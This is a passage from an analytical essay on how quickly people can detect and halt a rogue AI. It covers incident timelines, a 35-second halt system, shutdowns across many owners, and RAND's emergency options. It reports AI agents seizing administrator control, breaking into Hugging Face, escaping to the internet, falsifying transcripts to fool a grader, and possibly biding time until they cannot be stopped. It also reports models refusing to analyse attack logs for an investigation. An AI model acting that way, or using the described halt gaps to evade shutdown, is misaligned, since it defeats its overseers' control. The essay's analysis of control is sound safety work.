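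The earlier warnings are more troubling than the eight days. On 27 June, staff noticed the activity and traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue for another week, until the outage. The late-May observations never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. The final order to stop the tests came about 54 days after those observations, and better sensors would not have prevented most of that delay.

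Even the last response came five and a half hours after the alert. While staff investigated, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

### Stopping an AI inside one company

OpenAI became much faster at noticing and responding to worrying activity after July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they haven't yet agreed on the cause.

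The new system soon faced a real case. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. People therefore needed more than two hours after the alert to decide and act.

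OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers to internet access.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards, including a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a job needs permission each time it requires more output from the model, and the system denies permission once someone has marked the job for stopping. The delay occurs because computers store recent permissions temporarily, so an old one can remain valid for up to 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the control system itself fails, so an AI couldn't keep running simply by breaking it.

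The difference between 35 seconds and two and a half hours could be decisive. The one-gigabit connection from the earlier example could copy a one-terabyte AI to another computer in two and a half hours, but less than half a percent of it in 35 seconds. An AI that thought 50 times faster than people, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, could do about five days' worth of human thinking in two and a half hours and about half an hour's worth in 35 seconds.

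But the 35 seconds start only when someone, or an automatic monitor, orders the halt. The system also covers only OpenAI's research computers. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate shutdown arrangements. The system can't stop a copy running somewhere else, or undo an instruction the AI has already given to a person or a machine.

Finding every copy of a model can take time even inside one company. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research models behind the break-in, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. This was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the computers and the models were no longer trying to escape.

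### Stopping an AI across many owners

Once an AI was running on other people's computers, its developer would have to persuade them to act. Suppose that *n* owners all agree to shut it down and that each takes an average time *m*, with the same chance of finishing in every hour that remains. The last of them will finish, on average, after

$$t_{\text{last}} = m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

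If each owner takes one day on average to shut the AI down, waiting for all of them takes about five days with 100 owners and about seven and a half with 1,000. Having many owners therefore doesn't by itself make a shutdown hopelessly slow. An owner who never agrees is a much bigger problem, because the AI keeps running on that owner's computers indefinitely and can spread again from there.

Owners have reasons to refuse to stop. A company that stops first loses business to those that carry on, and a government may suspect that a rival's warning is a trick. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the companies might find it hard to agree. Later that month, OpenAI began a pause of its own, which it could do without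 anyone else's consent.

A government can force one company to act. American export controls kept Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. During that time, a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, became the top-ranked available model. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and its developer can't switch off those copies.

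International action would depend heavily on agreeing who was responsible. In the RAND exercise described earlier, Smith and colleagues found that players facing a global cyberattack by AI agents needed to attribute the attack properly before they could shape an international response. A country that blamed a rival for an AI's attack might retaliate against a government whose help it needed.

### RAND's three options against a rogue AI

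If owners could not or would not shut an AI down, a government might try to stop it everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to do this that one actor could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone. The times and damage in the table are rough estimates from physics and past events, not Vermeer's figures.

| Option | What it would do | Time to take effect | Likely damage |
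|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Destroy electronics and power supplies with an electromagnetic pulse | Under an hour after the order, if the missiles are ready | Blackouts that could last months or years, and a risk of nuclear war |
| A global internet shutdown | Stop copies of the AI from communicating and spreading | Hours in a cooperative country, perhaps never worldwide | Loss of payments, communications and supply chains |
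| A specialised "tool AI" | Hunt down the rogue AI or deny it computers | Hours to spread, but months or years to build and test | Broken networks, or a second AI that people can't control |

An explosion at a height *h* can affect only the part of the Earth in its line of sight. If *R* is the Earth's radius, that share is

$$f = \frac{h}{2(R+h)}$$

A nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 km is in line of sight of about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole Earth would take at least 34 explosions, even with no overlap. The United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb at that height over the Pacific in 1962. It knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and its radiation later disabled several satellites. Modern electronics are more delicate, but a well-shielded data centre with its own power might keep working after the hospitals around it had stopped. People would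 then need new transformers, which can take years to arrive.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage. Egypt's government did this in January 2011 by ordering a handful of companies to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within about half an hour. But the worldwide internet has more than 70,000 separately run networks, and no single authority can shut them all down. A shutdown would also leave the AI running inside each data centre, and the people trying to find it would lose their easiest way to communicate.

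A tool AI could be more selective, but it might also cause disruption. In 2003 someone released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm from infected computers and tried to install the missing security update. It spread so aggressively that it clogged networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy. A tool AI would also face active resistance from the misaligned AI.

None of the three options is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). It reports that the study found huge uncertainties, severe collateral damage and great practical obstacles in each. The two most destructive options would work best early, before the AI had protected itself, but that is when leaders would have the least evidence to justify them.

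### Whether people would use the time

The best argument that delay helps people is that a long plan gives them many chances to discover it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that someone exposes an AI's plan. The chance of exposure is then about 4% over two weeks and 79% over 18 months. People can also learn between incidents. OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, but in September it noticed a much simpler escape within 15 minutes.

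The calculation treats each week as an independent chance of exposure, but a disguise that works this week will probably work next week. People also have to act on what they notice. OpenAI's staff had seen part of what the agents were doing in May and June, but the agents still reached Hugging Face in July.

Disagreement could use up much of the time to respond, even when everyone has the same facts. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that some prominent technologists feared the break-in was only the start of agents taking over the internet, while many security experts thought basic security could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress. People will want to fix security and carry on if they blame weak security, or slow down if they blame the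 AI.

Governments may be slower still. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. They had little optimism about most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered, and grew more sceptical with each round. They answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed some minds.

People also increasingly need AI to investigate AI. Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". If a widely used model were under investigation, investigators might have to choose between working without AI and trusting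 a system that could be involved in the incident.

A misaligned AI could mislead investigators by falsifying the records they rely on. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though they were trying to fool an automatic marker, not to hide a takeover. A misaligned AI that was willing to wait might also behave well until people could no longer stop it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

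Based on evidence from 2026, people would probably waste much of any delay. They are getting faster at stopping an AI that visibly breaks rules on one company's computers, but they have shown much less ability to deal with one that looks useful or runs in several countries.

### Preparations that would shorten the response

Much of the delay in July came from leaving decisions until the incident had begun. OpenAI now plans to set out in advance which behaviour staff must report, who investigates it and who can order a halt. Automatic pauses would save more time and need not disrupt work much. A job stopped by false alarms for two hours every week would lose just over 1% of its running time. Monitoring is a larger burden, requiring roughly 20% as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors.

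Pausing a training run is easy compared with pausing an AI that runs a power grid. To stop the grid's AI safely, operators would need manual controls and trained staff, and they would have to keep paying those staff even though the AI makes them unnecessary on most days.

Faster disclosure would help other companies look for the same problem. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 happened the previous October. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases involving other companies can take longer. An Illinois bill would require companies to report critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. An AI that can copy itself in hours could do so before that deadline, so companies also need a way to warn one another immediately.

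The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation into why an AI misbehaved could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Outside investigators could start sooner if they already had access. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, ten days after the alert, and had to return twice for more data.

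Shutting down an AI running on chips with many different owners would take the most preparation. Governments would need to know where large numbers of AI chips are, have the legal power to order a halt, and have working contacts in other countries. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that AI companies jointly control the pace of development, with governments helping them to coordinate and monitor it. The participants could use the same arrangements to relay an emergency halt order if they had rehearsed it and could reach each other without the networks they might have to switch off.

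Some preparations help even if people disagree about the cause. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to become more resilient so that its leaders have more options, whatever course AI takes. Spare control boards, backup clocks and radios that work without the internet would give people more time to debate before an attack became irreversible.
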